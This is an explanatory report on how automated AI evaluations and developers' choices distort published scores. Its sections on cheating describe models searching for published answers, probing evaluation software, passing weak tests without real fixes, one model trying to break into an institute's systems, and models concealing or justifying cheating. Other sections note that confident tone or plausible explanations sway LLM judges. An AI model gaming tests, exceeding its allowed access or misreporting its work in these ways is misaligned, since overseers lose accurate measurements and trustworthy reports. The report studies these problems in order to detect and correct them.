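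The checker's main drawback is that it certifies only about 23% of reported results. Of the 126 labelled numbers it did not certify, 80 were also traceable, so an auditor who treated "not verified" as "false" would have been wrong about most of them. The checker missed some true claims because a sentence contained several numbers, which diluted the overlap, and others because an unrelated log line happened to match better. Certification also does not detect bad experimental design, even when a number comes from exactly the experiment the paper describes.

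Given the same evidence, an LLM judge, Claude Opus 5.5, recognised more of the traceable numbers than the checker did, missing very few, but it also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, compared with 7 for the checker. Of the 52 numbers that both methods accepted and that the researchers had not used for tuning, 51 were traceable. An auditor could reasonably accept numbers that pass both methods and have a person check the rest.

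The researchers also ran the checker on 99 submissions, containing 14,577 numbers in total. On average it certified 76% of GPT-6 Astra's numbers and 63% of GPT-5.6 Sol's, but only between 8% and 17% for each of the other agents. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 14%, even though the official judge had rated its integrity almost as highly as Sol's. The official judge had only two or three criteria per paper on whether numbers could be traced, so Alfaqeeh and colleagues hypothesize that Opus 5.5 reported its headline results correctly but was less careful with the rest.

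They are probably wrong to attribute the whole gap between agents to how traceable the numbers are, and none of it to how easy the files are to read. To certify 63% of Sol's numbers, the checker must recognise more than half of Sol's traceable ones, but across all the agents it recognises only about a third. Sol may label its files more clearly, which helps an auditor but doesn't make the numbers more accurate.

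### A more lenient judge

The figure of 21 passes in 135 also depends on which model grades the submissions. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of them with the same instructions and criteria. Claude passed 12, while the official judge, GPT-6 Astra, had passed 6. Claude passed 7 that Astra had failed and failed 1 that Astra had passed.

Each judge was consistent when it graded the same submission again, so random variation doesn't explain the difference. No human experts were asked to settle the disagreements, so it's unclear which judge was too strict or too lenient. The judges also ran in different harnesses, which may have affected their verdicts.

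GPT-6 Astra graded its own papers along with everyone else's and gave itself the most passes, which raises a concern about bias. But the second judge, Claude Opus 5.5, also found the fewest faults in the OpenAI agents' papers, followed by those of Anthropic's agents and then those of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. So the ranking of these three groups doesn't come only from an OpenAI model favouring its own company.

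Opus 5.5 may in turn have favoured Anthropic's agents. The share of criteria it marked as failed was 8.6 percentage points lower than Astra's for Anthropic's agents and 2.2 points lower for OpenAI's. That difference could be due to chance, and the share for OpenAI's agents had little room to fall, since Astra had failed them on only 3.5% of criteria. Proportionally, the share fell more for OpenAI's agents than for Anthropic's.

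The most favourable evidence for research agents also comes from AI judges. The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026) that nearly a thousand agents from 35 laboratories produced 936 studies on the preprint platform alphaXiv between August and November 2026. The agents attached their code and data, reran one another's experiments and publicly withdrew claims that turned out to be wrong. Two AI judges compared 202 of the agents' papers with similar preprints by people, without knowing which were which. They gave the agents' papers an average of 9.32 out of 10 for how well the conclusions matched the evidence, and the people's papers 7.23.

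Reruns by other agents may well have caught errors like those *Into the Unknown* found. But Luo and colleagues' judge did no better than chance when it had only the paper, so the high scores mean little unless the judges who gave them also checked the code and logs. The organisers have published the manuscripts, code, data and reviews, so other researchers can trace the reported numbers.

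## How do automated evaluations overstate what a model can do?

An automated evaluation overstates a model's ability when it gives credit for an answer the model got without solving the task, or when its grader accepts a wrong answer.

### From task to total

Suppose a model can solve 40 of the 100 programming tasks in a benchmark. The tasks come from public software projects that have already published their fixes. The model has internet access during the run because it has to install software, and it finds and copies the published fixes for five tasks it couldn't have solved. Some of the tests used for grading are also weak, and they let four wrong solutions through. The model scores 49%, nine points too high. Nobody meant to inflate the score, and the score alone doesn't show which passes were real.

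Agents make this harder to prevent. As NIST explains, a model that can write and run code can pass a test in many ways that the evaluator never intended. Evaluators call it *cheating* when the model uses a method that the task's scope or rules exclude.

### Cheating by the tested model

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published an analysis of cheating in its own tests of models' hacking skills. In each task, the model has to find a hidden string of characters in a simulated computer system while following rules about what it may attack and how. AISI used an LLM monitor to read the full record of each run and flag attempts to cheat. These attempts included searching the internet for solutions, attacking systems outside the task and probing the evaluation software for the answer.

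All five models tried to cheat in some runs. The monitor flagged 14.1% of GPT-5.4's runs (67 of 475), 12.6% of GPT-5.6 Sol's, 11.4% of GPT-5.5's, 9.1% of Claude Opus 4.7's and 7.8% of Claude Mythos Preview's, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

These rates include failed attempts, so they don't show how much cheating would have raised the scores. AISI reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes a capability result, and to the best of its knowledge no successful cheating remains in those results. The rates are still minimums, because the monitor misses some attempts. AISI tested the monitor on cheating that people had already found, but the analysis doesn't include the share it missed. If the monitor caught 80% of attempts, for example, GPT-5.4's true rate would be about 18%.

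Asking the models afterwards would not have been a reliable check, because they described their cheating as wrong less than half of the time. Often they admitted the action but said that the rules allowed it, which AISI thinks may sometimes be a genuine misunderstanding. Their written reasoning was little better. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning in 87% of its cheating cases, because it decides when to reason in writing. It also reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning showed no sign of the unauthorised action in 40% of its cases.

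AISI found no clear trend between a model's ability and its rate of cheating, and concludes that the details of training matter a good deal. Models can also cheat when a task is impossible. AISI had misconfigured one test, leaving it with no solution, and a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's evaluation systems. The attempt failed but set off a security alert.

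NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) searched its own logs in 2025 and found far less cheating. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman divide the cases into *solution contamination*, where the model gets information that reveals the solution, and *grader gaming*, where it satisfies the automatic scoring without doing the intended task.

| Benchmark | Kind of cheating | What the model did | Share of runs passed this way |
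|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | Solution contamination | Found published answers online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | Solution contamination | Read a later version of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Grader gaming | Wrote code that passed the tests without properly fixing the fault | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, internal version (security flaws) | Grader gaming | Caused the required effect without using the intended flaw | 4.8% |

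In *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025), CAISI describes how it found these cases. It gave three LLM reviewers each transcript and the task's intended solution, then averaged their confidence that the model had cheated. People then confirmed every successful case. The method can still miss cases, so these figures are also minimums.

The averages also hide differences between models. All five cases of grader gaming on SWE-bench Verified came from OpenAI's o4-mini, in about 1% of its 498 tasks. Attempts were much more common than successes. For instance, every model tried at least once to guess the answer to a Cybench puzzle, but CAISI found that no guess worked.

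### How much cheating adds to a score

Researchers at the security company Dreadnode got a much larger figure on the same hacking benchmark. Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models the 23 medium-difficulty puzzles from Cybench, along with a web search tool and no rule against using it to find solutions. The models passed 210 of 506 attempts, or 41.5%. A Claude model, a pattern-matching program and a human reviewer then checked the transcripts and found signs of cheating in 78 of the passes, or 37.1%. Removing those leaves

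$$41.5\% \times (1 - 0.371) = 26.1\%$$

The 78 passes are 15.4% of all attempts, about fifty times the share that CAISI found on Cybench. Newer models and a ready-made search tool probably explain part of the difference, as does the definition of cheating. Kouremetis and colleagues counted any search that named the puzzle or its competition, so a model could find nothing, solve the puzzle honestly and still have its pass classed as cheating. It is also debatable whether a model cheats by searching when nobody has told it not to, but if it downloaded the answer, the pass doesn't measure its hacking skills.

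The researchers repeated the experiment with two prompts. In one, they told the model to solve the puzzle legitimately, without searching for the solution or reading it from the test's files. In the other, they listed the forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure.

| | No rule | Rule | Rule with threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts with signs of cheating | 33.0% | 18.6% | 8.5% |
| Passes with signs of cheating | 37.1% | 14.7% | 5.9% |
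| All passes | 41.5% | 42.2% | 36.6% |
| Clean passes | 26.1% | 36.0% | 34.4% |

*The middle column covers 21 models, because one ended most of its attempts without doing anything.*

The prompts clearly helped. The results also suggest that 26.1% underestimates what the models could do, because the share of clean passes rose by eight to ten points when cheating was prohibited. Without the prohibition, Claude Opus 4.8 passed 19 puzzles, only eight of them cleanly, so its score looks inflated to more than twice its proper size. With the prohibition, it passed 20, all cleanly. GPT-5.4, whose results are the basis for the paper's claim that cheating inflated scores by up to five times, went from two clean passes to nine.

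So a model that looks up an answer could often have found it without cheating. The original 41.5% was 5.5 to 7 points too high compared with the clean passes under the two stricter prompts. That is still a large gap, but well below the 15 points that the paper attributes to cheating. This comparison assumes that the reviewers caught nearly all the cheating under those prompts.

Some models went on cheating. Under the strictest prompt, eight of the 22 still produced a total of eleven cheated passes. Searches of the web fell from 161 attempts to 25, but attempts to get the answer from the test environment itself rose from 15 to 20, and seven models that had never tried this without a rule now did so. A prompt may therefore move some of the cheating elsewhere. (For individual models the evidence is thin, since each tried each puzzle once per prompt. By the researchers' own estimate, a difference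 of four puzzles or fewer could be chance.)

The rules may also explain why AISI's rates were lower. In Dreadnode's tests, GPT-5.4 cheated or tried to in 56.5% of attempts without a rule, 30.4% with the rule and 8.7% with the threat. AISI's tasks always have rules, and GPT-5.4's rate on them was 14.1%. But the two sets of tasks differ in other ways, and a model's rate can vary widely between kinds of task. Kouremetis and colleagues cite a 2025 METR study in which models exploited the scoring in 0.7% of runs on general tasks and over 30% of runs on research engineering tasks.

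### Three results for one model

An evaluator that detects cheating must still decide how to score it. METR faced this decision when it measured the *time horizon* of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need for them. On METR's usual harness, GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher rate of detected cheating than any other public model. In one task, it extracted hidden code that described the expected answer.

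METR normally counts such attempts as failures, which gave a horizon of 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, and leaving them out gave 71 hours. The Dreadnode results can be scored in the same three ways, though the third score has to be calculated. Of the 339 attempts without signs of cheating, 132 passed, or 38.9%.

| Treatment of cheating | GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, METR | Average pass rate without a rule, Kouremetis and colleagues |
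|---|---|---|
| Count as success | over 270 hours | 41.5% |
| Leave out | 71 hours (13 to 11,400) | 38.9% |
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours (5 to 40) | 26.1% |

*The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.*

The choice matters far more for a time horizon because the estimate depends heavily on a few very long tasks. When METR left out the cheating attempts, it had no data for several of these tasks. The interval from 13 to 11,400 hours is too wide to give a useful estimate.

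Each choice has a flaw. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving it out drops tasks that the model may have cheated on because they were hard. Counting it as failure protects best against overstatement, but it assumes that the model couldn't have solved the task honestly. That assumption can be very wrong, as it was for Claude Opus 4.8. METR regards none of the three numbers as a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmark results and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

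OpenAI supplied some of those other results and had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says the review was meant to protect confidential information and changed none of METR's conclusions. It also warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### Correcting for a judge's mistakes

Grader mistakes can also make a score too high, even when the model follows the rules. Suppose a judge accepts 95% of good answers and 10% of bad ones. If 40% of a model's answers are good, the accepted good answers make up 0.95 × 40% = 38% of the total and the accepted bad ones make up 0.10 × 60% = 6%, so the model scores 44% instead of 40%.

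More generally, let *θ* be the true share of good answers, *p* the share the judge accepts, *a* its acceptance rate for good answers and *b* its acceptance rate for bad ones. Then

$$p = a\theta + b(1-\theta) = b + (a-b)\,\theta$$

and solving for *θ* gives the correction:

$$\theta = \frac{p-b}{a-b}$$

In the example, the formula gives (0.44 − 0.10)/(0.95 − 0.10) = 0.40. Epidemiologists have long used it to work out how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for LLM judges.

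The same judge can also understate a score. If 90% of the answers are good, it accepts only 86.5%, because it has many good answers to reject by mistake and few bad ones to accept. The two kinds of mistake cancel when the true score is *b*/(1 − *a* + *b*), here about 67%. The raw score is too high below that point and too low above it. The mistakes also shrink the gap between weak and strong models. For example, true scores of 40% and 60% come out as 44% and 61%.

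The evaluator has to estimate *a* and *b* by having people label some of the answers, which adds uncertainty. With 100 good and 100 bad labelled answers, the variance formula from Lee, Zeng and colleagues implies a margin of error of about 4.6 points either way in the example, even with unlimited test questions. So 200 labels remove a four-point bias but leave a margin of error slightly larger than that bias. More labels would reduce the margin.

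### When the correction fails

The correction divides by *a* − *b*, which measures how well the judge tells good answers from bad. If a judge accepts 55% of good answers and 45% of bad ones, the divisor is 0.1 and every error in *p* or *b* becomes ten times larger. If it accepts both equally often, the formula has no solution, since the verdicts contain no information.

Correcting for the judge's errors can also mislead, because its error rates may depend on which model it is grading. Suppose two models each give good answers 40% of the time. The judge accepts 95% of the good answers from either model, but it accepts 10% of the first model's bad answers and 25% of the second's, perhaps because the second writes more convincingly. The raw scores are 44% and 53%. If the evaluator measures the judge's error rates only on the first model and applies them to both, the corrected scores are 40%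 and about 51%. The correction widens the second model's false lead from nine points to nearly eleven.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a much larger error in a real comparison of two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions with known answers. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's, but the judge, Mistral Large, scored it 12.7 points lower. Correcting the scores with the same error rates for both models put Gemma 33 points lower, with a confidence interval that excluded any lead for Gemma. The judge hardly distinguished Gemma's correct answers from its incorrect ones (*a* − *b* was 0.09, against 0.38 for Qwen).

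Estimating the error rates separately for each model removed the false confidence but left an interval from 64 points behind to 53 ahead. Fiedler got the direction right with PPI++, which starts from the true accuracy in the labelled sample and uses the judge's verdicts only to refine it. It put Gemma 14.9 points ahead, which was still too large a lead. He advises measuring *a* − *b* for every model before trusting any comparison, and weakening the claim when that difference is low or varies between models. This is sensible, but it removes much of the cost advantage of an LLM judge, because people have to label answers from each model.

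### Judges that favour their own answers

One reason a judge's errors might differ between models is *self-preference*, a tendency to favour its own answers or those of related models. A developer that uses its own model as the judge would then get an inflated score for that model.

Models can favor their own answers even when they judge against clear criteria. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had twelve models mark answers against yes-or-no criteria that a program could also check, such as whether a piece of code passes a given test. On the coding benchmark, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to wrongly pass its own faulty code as faulty code from unrelated models. However, 97% of GPT-5's verdicts were right, so the bias can have affected only a few. On a benchmark of simple instructions, such as avoiding commas,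 only two of the twelve judges showed statistically significant self-preference.

Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference shifted scores on HealthBench, a test of medical chat assistants, by up to 10 points, which is enough to change a ranking. GPT-5 rated itself about 4 points higher than a panel of judges did. But several judges, including both Llama models, scored their own answers more harshly than other models' answers. HealthBench has no programmatic check, so the researchers had to treat the panel's majority vote as the truth.

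A judge that seems to favour its own answers may just be unable to tell that they are worse. If it got a maths problem wrong, it will probably struggle to find the error in any incorrect solution, including its own. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's inferior answer with an equally inferior one from another model. On one set of general requests, Qwen2.5-7B gave its own inferior answers an average vote of 37.6% against better ones, only 4.9 points more than it gave another model's inferior answers. Across their reproductions of four earlier studies, the judge's uncertainty about such answers accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and about half of the results stopped being statistically significant. The models were mostly small and are now old, but the objection applies to any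 study without such a comparison.

Hiding the author's name has had mixed results in reducing LLM judges' preference for their own answers. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had models make selections instead of writing text, so that judges couldn't respond to a familiar style. Self-preference disappeared when the judges didn't know who had made a selection. Labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score, and labelling it as another's lowered it, regardless of who had made it. With written medical answers, however, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did, and that hiding the names removed only about 8% of the bias.

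The two results are consistent if judges respond both to labels and to the text itself, including its style and the medical opinions it contains. A judge can favour an answer that matches the opinion it would give, without recognising its author. Passing a mistake has much the same effect on the score whether the judge does so through favouritism or because it would have made the same mistake. In both cases, an evaluator has good reason to choose a judge from a different model family.

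Using several judges also helps, though less than one might hope. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote among five model families reduced self-preference without eliminating it. According to *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), judges tend to make the same mistakes, so adding more of them improves accuracy less than it would if their errors were independent. (The second judge that regraded the research papers, by contrast, disagreed with the first often enough to double the number of passes.)

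### Confident and plausible answers

An answer's tone can also affect the judge's verdict. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers rewrote one of two competing answers to sound more assertive. With an ordinary judging prompt, the probability that the judge chose the more assertive answer rose by 4 to 11 percentage points. One alternative prompting method kept the shift to 2 points or less, but another increased it to between 8 and 14, so a more elaborate judging method does not guarantee a fairer result.

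An explanation can sway an automated judge even if it isn't written to persuade. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested judges on answers to questions about images. With the image, question and answer unchanged, adding an ordinary plausible explanation changed the judgements about as much, on average, as adding deliberate persuasion. A model could therefore raise its score by giving plausible explanations for its wrong answers.

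Judges have improved since the early ones, but perhaps not since 2024. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) reports twelve tests that each change something that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the answers or their emotional tone. On average, GPT-3.5 Turbo changed 14.0 more verdicts per 100 than chance would produce, compared with 8.7 for GPT-4o and a median of 9.7 for five judges from 2026. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* found that more accurate judges were less sensitive to the order of the answers, but one of the strongest judges it tested, MiniMax-M2.7, still changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the two answers swapped places.

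Evaluators can correct for order effects by asking the judge twice, with the answers swapped the second time. Tone is harder to correct for because a confident manner is part of the answer. If a model has learned to sound confident, the judge's *b* will be higher for that model than for others, and this is when using the same correction for every model causes the largest errors.

### Scores that are too low

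Automated evaluations can also understate what a model can do. In 2026 OpenAI audited two software repair benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, and found tests that reject correct solutions. For example, a test might require an error message with exact wording that the task description never mentioned.

If 10 tasks in 100 have tests that require details the task doesn't give, a model that can solve everything should score about 90. A score of 96 would be suspicious, because the model must have matched those details on at least six tasks. It may have seen the published fixes. Faulty tests can therefore understate the ability of an honest model and reward one that has the answers.

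Both kinds of error can affect the same benchmark. Kouremetis and colleagues cite an analysis called DeepSWE, which found that 18% to 25% of Claude Opus's passes on SWE-bench Pro came from finding the fix in the project's stored history. The two errors may partly cancel in the total, but we have no reason to expect that for each model, since models differ in how often they cheat.

Measures against cheating can also lower scores by blocking legitimate work. In *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, CAISI says it now runs its coding tests entirely offline. It allows approved websites in hacking tests because models had also used the internet legitimately, for example to read documentation. An earlier rule forbade models to look up any additional information about a security flaw. This prevented them from downloading the affected program's source code, which human researchers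 often do, so CAISI rewrote the rule to allow it. Dreadnode's strictest prompt may have had a similar effect. Claude Opus 4.8 had 14 clean passes under that prompt, down from 20 under the milder rule. The drop is larger than the researchers would expect from chance in a single comparison, but one such drop among 22 models isn't very surprising.

Finally, a model may fail because nobody has set it up well. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* points out that a pass rate doesn't show how many more tasks the model could solve if engineers put more effort into adapting the agent. In a test of dangerous abilities, underestimating the model is the more worrying mistake, because someone who wants to misuse it may make that effort.

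## How do developers' choices inflate published scores?

A developer can inflate a published score without altering any results, because it chooses which version of a model to test, how many times to test it, which benchmark to use, which rivals to compare it with and what software to run it with. Staff usually care how the scores come out, and they can make many of these choices after seeing some of the results. Weak graders and leaked answers would distort scores even if nobody at the company cared.

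### What a high score is worth

A top score brings press coverage as well as sales and funding, and probably makes hiring easier. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* that public rankings also help researchers decide which techniques to pursue.

A company that doesn't select its best result looks worse than rivals that do. Suppose two companies have models that would each average 70% over many runs. The first publishes a single run, which scores 70%. The second tests ten variants and publishes the best, which scores 73%. A buyer who sees only the two numbers will prefer the second company. If the first then starts selecting too, both publish 73%, so neither has an advantage and readers overestimate both models. Whatever its rival does, each company looks better if it selects, unless readers find out and think less of it.

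### The best of ten variants

The extra three points come from chance. If a model's true score is *θ* and the test has *n* questions, the standard error of a measured score is √(*θ*(1 − *θ*)/*n*). For a true score of 70% and 500 questions, that is about 2 points. The best of *N* equally good variants will on average score

$$\theta + c_N\sqrt{\frac{\theta(1-\theta)}{n}}$$

where *c_N* is the average highest value among *N* independent draws from a standard normal distribution. For ten variants *c_N* is 1.54, so the best one reads about 3 points too high.

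| Variants tested | Average excess of the best score, 500 questions |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 1.2 points |
| 5 | 2.4 points |
| 10 | 3.2 points |
| 27 | 4.1 points |
| 100 | 5.1 points |

Most of the inflation comes from the first few variants. A longer test reduces it. With 5,000 questions, the best of ten variants would score only about 1 point too high.

The formula assumes that the variants' errors are independent, but variants of one model usually answer the same questions. If the test happens to contain many questions that suit this family of models, all ten scores rise together, which doesn't add to the gain from choosing the highest. This shared luck stays in the published score, but it is as likely to lower the score as to raise it. If the errors have a correlation of *ρ*, the excess is multiplied by √(1 − *ρ*), so a correlation of 0.75 halves it to about 1.6 points.

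### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Developers have been able to select in this way on Chatbot Arena (later renamed LMArena and now Arena), one of the most influential public rankings. Visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A statistical method converts the votes into scores. A lead of *d* points means an expected win rate of 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)), so a model 100 points ahead should win about 64% of the time. The leading models are much closer than that. When Hays and colleagues were writing, the top model won only 58% of its votes against the twentieth.

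Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined data covering two million votes and 243 models. They found that some developers had tested many unreleased variants at once and didn't have to publish the scores of those they dropped. They counted 27 private variants that Meta tested between January and March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4, and ten that Google tested in the same period. They found none from academic laboratories.

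The researchers couldn't see how the private variants had scored, so they tried the method themselves. They submitted the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, under two names, and the copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. They also submitted two different candidates for a larger model, and these scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

Most of the researchers worked for Cohere, a developer with its own models in the ranking, and they began the study because one of those models seemed to appear in too few votes. They disclose both facts. The ranking's operators also have an interest, since the ranking depends on developers' cooperation.

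LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the two copies' margins of error overlapped, so the scores don't show a real difference. That is true, as expected for identical models, but a developer who can keep the higher-scoring copy still benefits from chance. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points. By the formula above, keeping the higher-scoring of two identical copies would add about 6 points on average, and keeping the highest-scoring of 27 would add about 20.

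The two sides disagree most about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues put the gain in their simulation at about 100 points for ten variants in one passage, and at about 50 points for twenty in another. LMArena replies that the researchers chose the spread of scores in that simulation arbitrarily, and puts the gain at about 11 points after 50 variants with 3,000 votes each. A rough calculation for equally good variants gives about 14 points, so LMArena's figure is the more believable estimate of what luck alone adds. A gain of that size still matters, because a 17-point gap spanned four models in the experiment.

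LMArena also argues that private testing helps developers find their best model, which is partly right. Suppose ten variants differ in true ability by a standard deviation of 2 points on the 500-question test, on top of the 2 points of chance error. The highest score will exceed the average by about 4.4 points, and roughly half of that lead will be real. Retesting the chosen variant on new questions removes the half due to chance and keeps the real improvement.

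New votes also reduce inflation on the Arena. If a model's first 3,000 votes overstate its score by 11 points and it then collects 27,000 new ones, the excess falls to about 1 point, but the launch announcement will have gone out long before then.

A variant that really is better at winning votes may not be better at anything else. Developers receive user prompts when their models appear on the Arena, and Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mixture from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it gained little on other tasks. The operators reply that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses an LLM judge, so the result doesn't show what would happen with human voters. This is a fair objection to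 the size of the gain, but the experiment does show how a developer could train for one kind of test.

The operators deny favouring large companies. They say that any developer may test variants privately, that a policy published in March 2024 covered this, and that large companies submit more models because they make more. Singh and colleagues suspect that smaller developers didn't know they could test privately, which is compatible with the operators' account.

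The rules have since changed. Under the policy of LMArena (2025), a privately tested model gets a "preliminary" score until it has collected enough votes after release. Arena (2026) also requires a developer who wants a score listed before public release to confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical. If they differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it. Arena also publishes a range of plausible ranks beside each rank, which makes a lucky lead of a few points look less impressive.

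Developers may still test several variants anonymously and withdraw the ones they don't like. Singh and colleagues had asked the operators to publish every variant's score permanently and to set a limit on private tests, for example three at a time, but the 2026 policy does neither. (Hays and colleagues propose a ranking rule that would remove most of the benefit of entering near-copies.)

### Llama 4

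Meta released Llama 4 Maverick on 5 April 2025. Meta's announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), reported that an "experimental chat version" scored 1417 on LMArena, which put it in second place. People could download only a different version of Maverick.

LMArena published more than 2,000 of the votes after users asked questions. The votes showed that the experimental version tended to write long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). The model fell from second to fifth when the site's correction for length and formatting was applied. LMArena then tested the downloadable version, which ranked 32nd a week after the launch.

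LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). The rules had not specifically forbidden customised versions, as heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes, and Meta had disclosed that this version was unusual by putting "Experimental" in its name. But a reader of the announcement could easily have assumed that the downloadable model would score about the same.

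The fall from 2nd to 32nd makes the released model look worse than it was. The Decoder points out that many of the scores were close together and that an older Qwen model ranked above Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* reports that the model ranked 15th of 101 at its release on an index that combines many benchmarks.

Meta also faced the more serious accusation that it had trained the models on benchmark test sets. Ahmad Al-Dahle, its head of generative AI, denied this, saying "that's simply not true and we would never do that". He attributed the uneven quality users had noticed to services still setting up the models.

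In January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the "results were fudged a little bit". Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* quotes him as saying in the interview that the team "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results". This supports the complaint about versions and suggests that the practice went beyond the Arena. It doesn't support the separate accusation that Meta trained on test sets.

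LeCun was senior enough to hear what had happened, but he is not an ideal witness. According to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, he had said that he'd had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models since the first Llama, and he was leaving to start a company based on a rival technology. His statement is good evidence that people inside Meta knew of the practice, but weaker evidence about its details.

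Combining scores from different versions of a model can mislead even if every score is accurate. Suppose one version gets 80% in mathematics and 60% in conversation, and another gets 65% and 78%. A developer who publishes 80% and 78% under one product name implies that one model earned both scores, when neither version did. This is close to misattribution, because at least one score belongs to a version the customer doesn't get.

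LeCun said the affair also led Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, to lose confidence in everyone who had worked on the release and sideline the whole generative AI organisation. Getting caught can therefore hurt a team far more than a lower rank would have, but this deters selection only if outsiders can detect it. Outsiders could detect it in this case because Meta let anyone download the model and compare.

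### Choosing the test, the rival and the settings

Meta advertised that Llama 4 Scout could take in 10 million tokens (words or parts of words) at once. Part of its evidence was a retrieval test, in which a model has to find an item hidden in a long text. The site Fiction.live instead tested whether models could follow a long story and keep track of what each character knew. The Decoder reports that at 120,000 tokens, Scout got 15.6%, the larger Maverick 28.1% and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 90.6%. Both kinds of result can be accurate, since finding a sentence is easier than following a plot. But a customer who wants to analyse long contracts needs the second kind and could easily rely on the first instead.

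A developer's choice of rivals also affects how good its model looks. Meta's announcement compares Maverick with GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and two days later outside testers were comparing it with Gemini 2.5 Pro. A company selling a cheap model can reasonably compare it with other cheap models, but "best in its class" means little to readers unless they know who defined the class.

Small changes to evaluation settings can change scores considerably. The evaluation company Artificial Analysis initially rejected multiple-choice answers that Llama 4 worded as "The best answer is A". After it started accepting them, Scout's overall index rose from 36 to 43 and Maverick's from 49 to 50. The correction was fair because the original scores were too low. However, a developer running its own comparison will notice such problems sooner in its own model than in a rival's. If it fixes only the problems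 it notices, its model gains an advantage even though nobody has cheated.

Developers can also raise scores by using more computing power. If a model answers yes-or-no questions correctly 60% of the time, answering each question five times, with independent errors, and counting the majority answer raises its score to about 68%. This is a legitimate way to use a model, but it takes five times as much computing power. Comparing the result with a rival's single attempt would attribute the gain from the extra attempts to the model itself.

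The harness produced a much larger gap in September 2026, when the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The foundation organises ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of game-like environments whose rules the player has to work out. The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, which isn't tailored to any company, and 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in its context.

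Both numbers are correct. The first is the right one for comparing models under the same conditions. The second could be more useful to a customer who will use the model with OpenAI's features, if those features help as much with the customer's work as with the puzzles. Because the foundation disclosed both, readers could see that the change of harness added 37 points. If OpenAI's 99.9% had appeared alone beside a rival's score on the standard harness, most readers would have attributed the whole difference to the model.

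### When a low score is convenient

The incentive often reverses in tests of whether a model could help somebody build a weapon or attack a computer network. Developers have a reason to prefer a low score on these tests, because a high one may oblige them to add safeguards or delay a release.

Selective reporting works just as well for lowering a score. Suppose a developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that solves at least 50 of 100 dangerous tasks, and its model has a true success rate of 52%. The model has about a 31% chance of scoring below the threshold on a single test. If the developer runs three independent tests and reports the lowest score, the chance that it falls below the threshold rises to about 67%.

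A developer can also get a low score by giving the model a basic harness, few attempts or little computing power, or by counting refusals as failures. A model that refuses a task may still be able to do it, and someone who finds a way around the refusals will get whatever ability the model has.

Developers don't always benefit from low scores, because a high score on a hacking test also advertises a capable model. They might prefer a score high enough to impress customers but too low to require costly safeguards.

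Developers can overstate safety too when they describe a model's behaviour. Greenblatt also doubts Anthropic's system cards for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. In his post for Redwood Research, he says that he and many people he has talked to found the models worse behaved than the cards suggest. He suggests, as one possible cause, that the company has fitted its models too closely to its own measurements. This resembles the selection of lucky variants. If a company tries several training methods and keeps the one with the best safety scores, those scores will reflect luck as well as real improvement, and the model will keep any faults that the tests miss.

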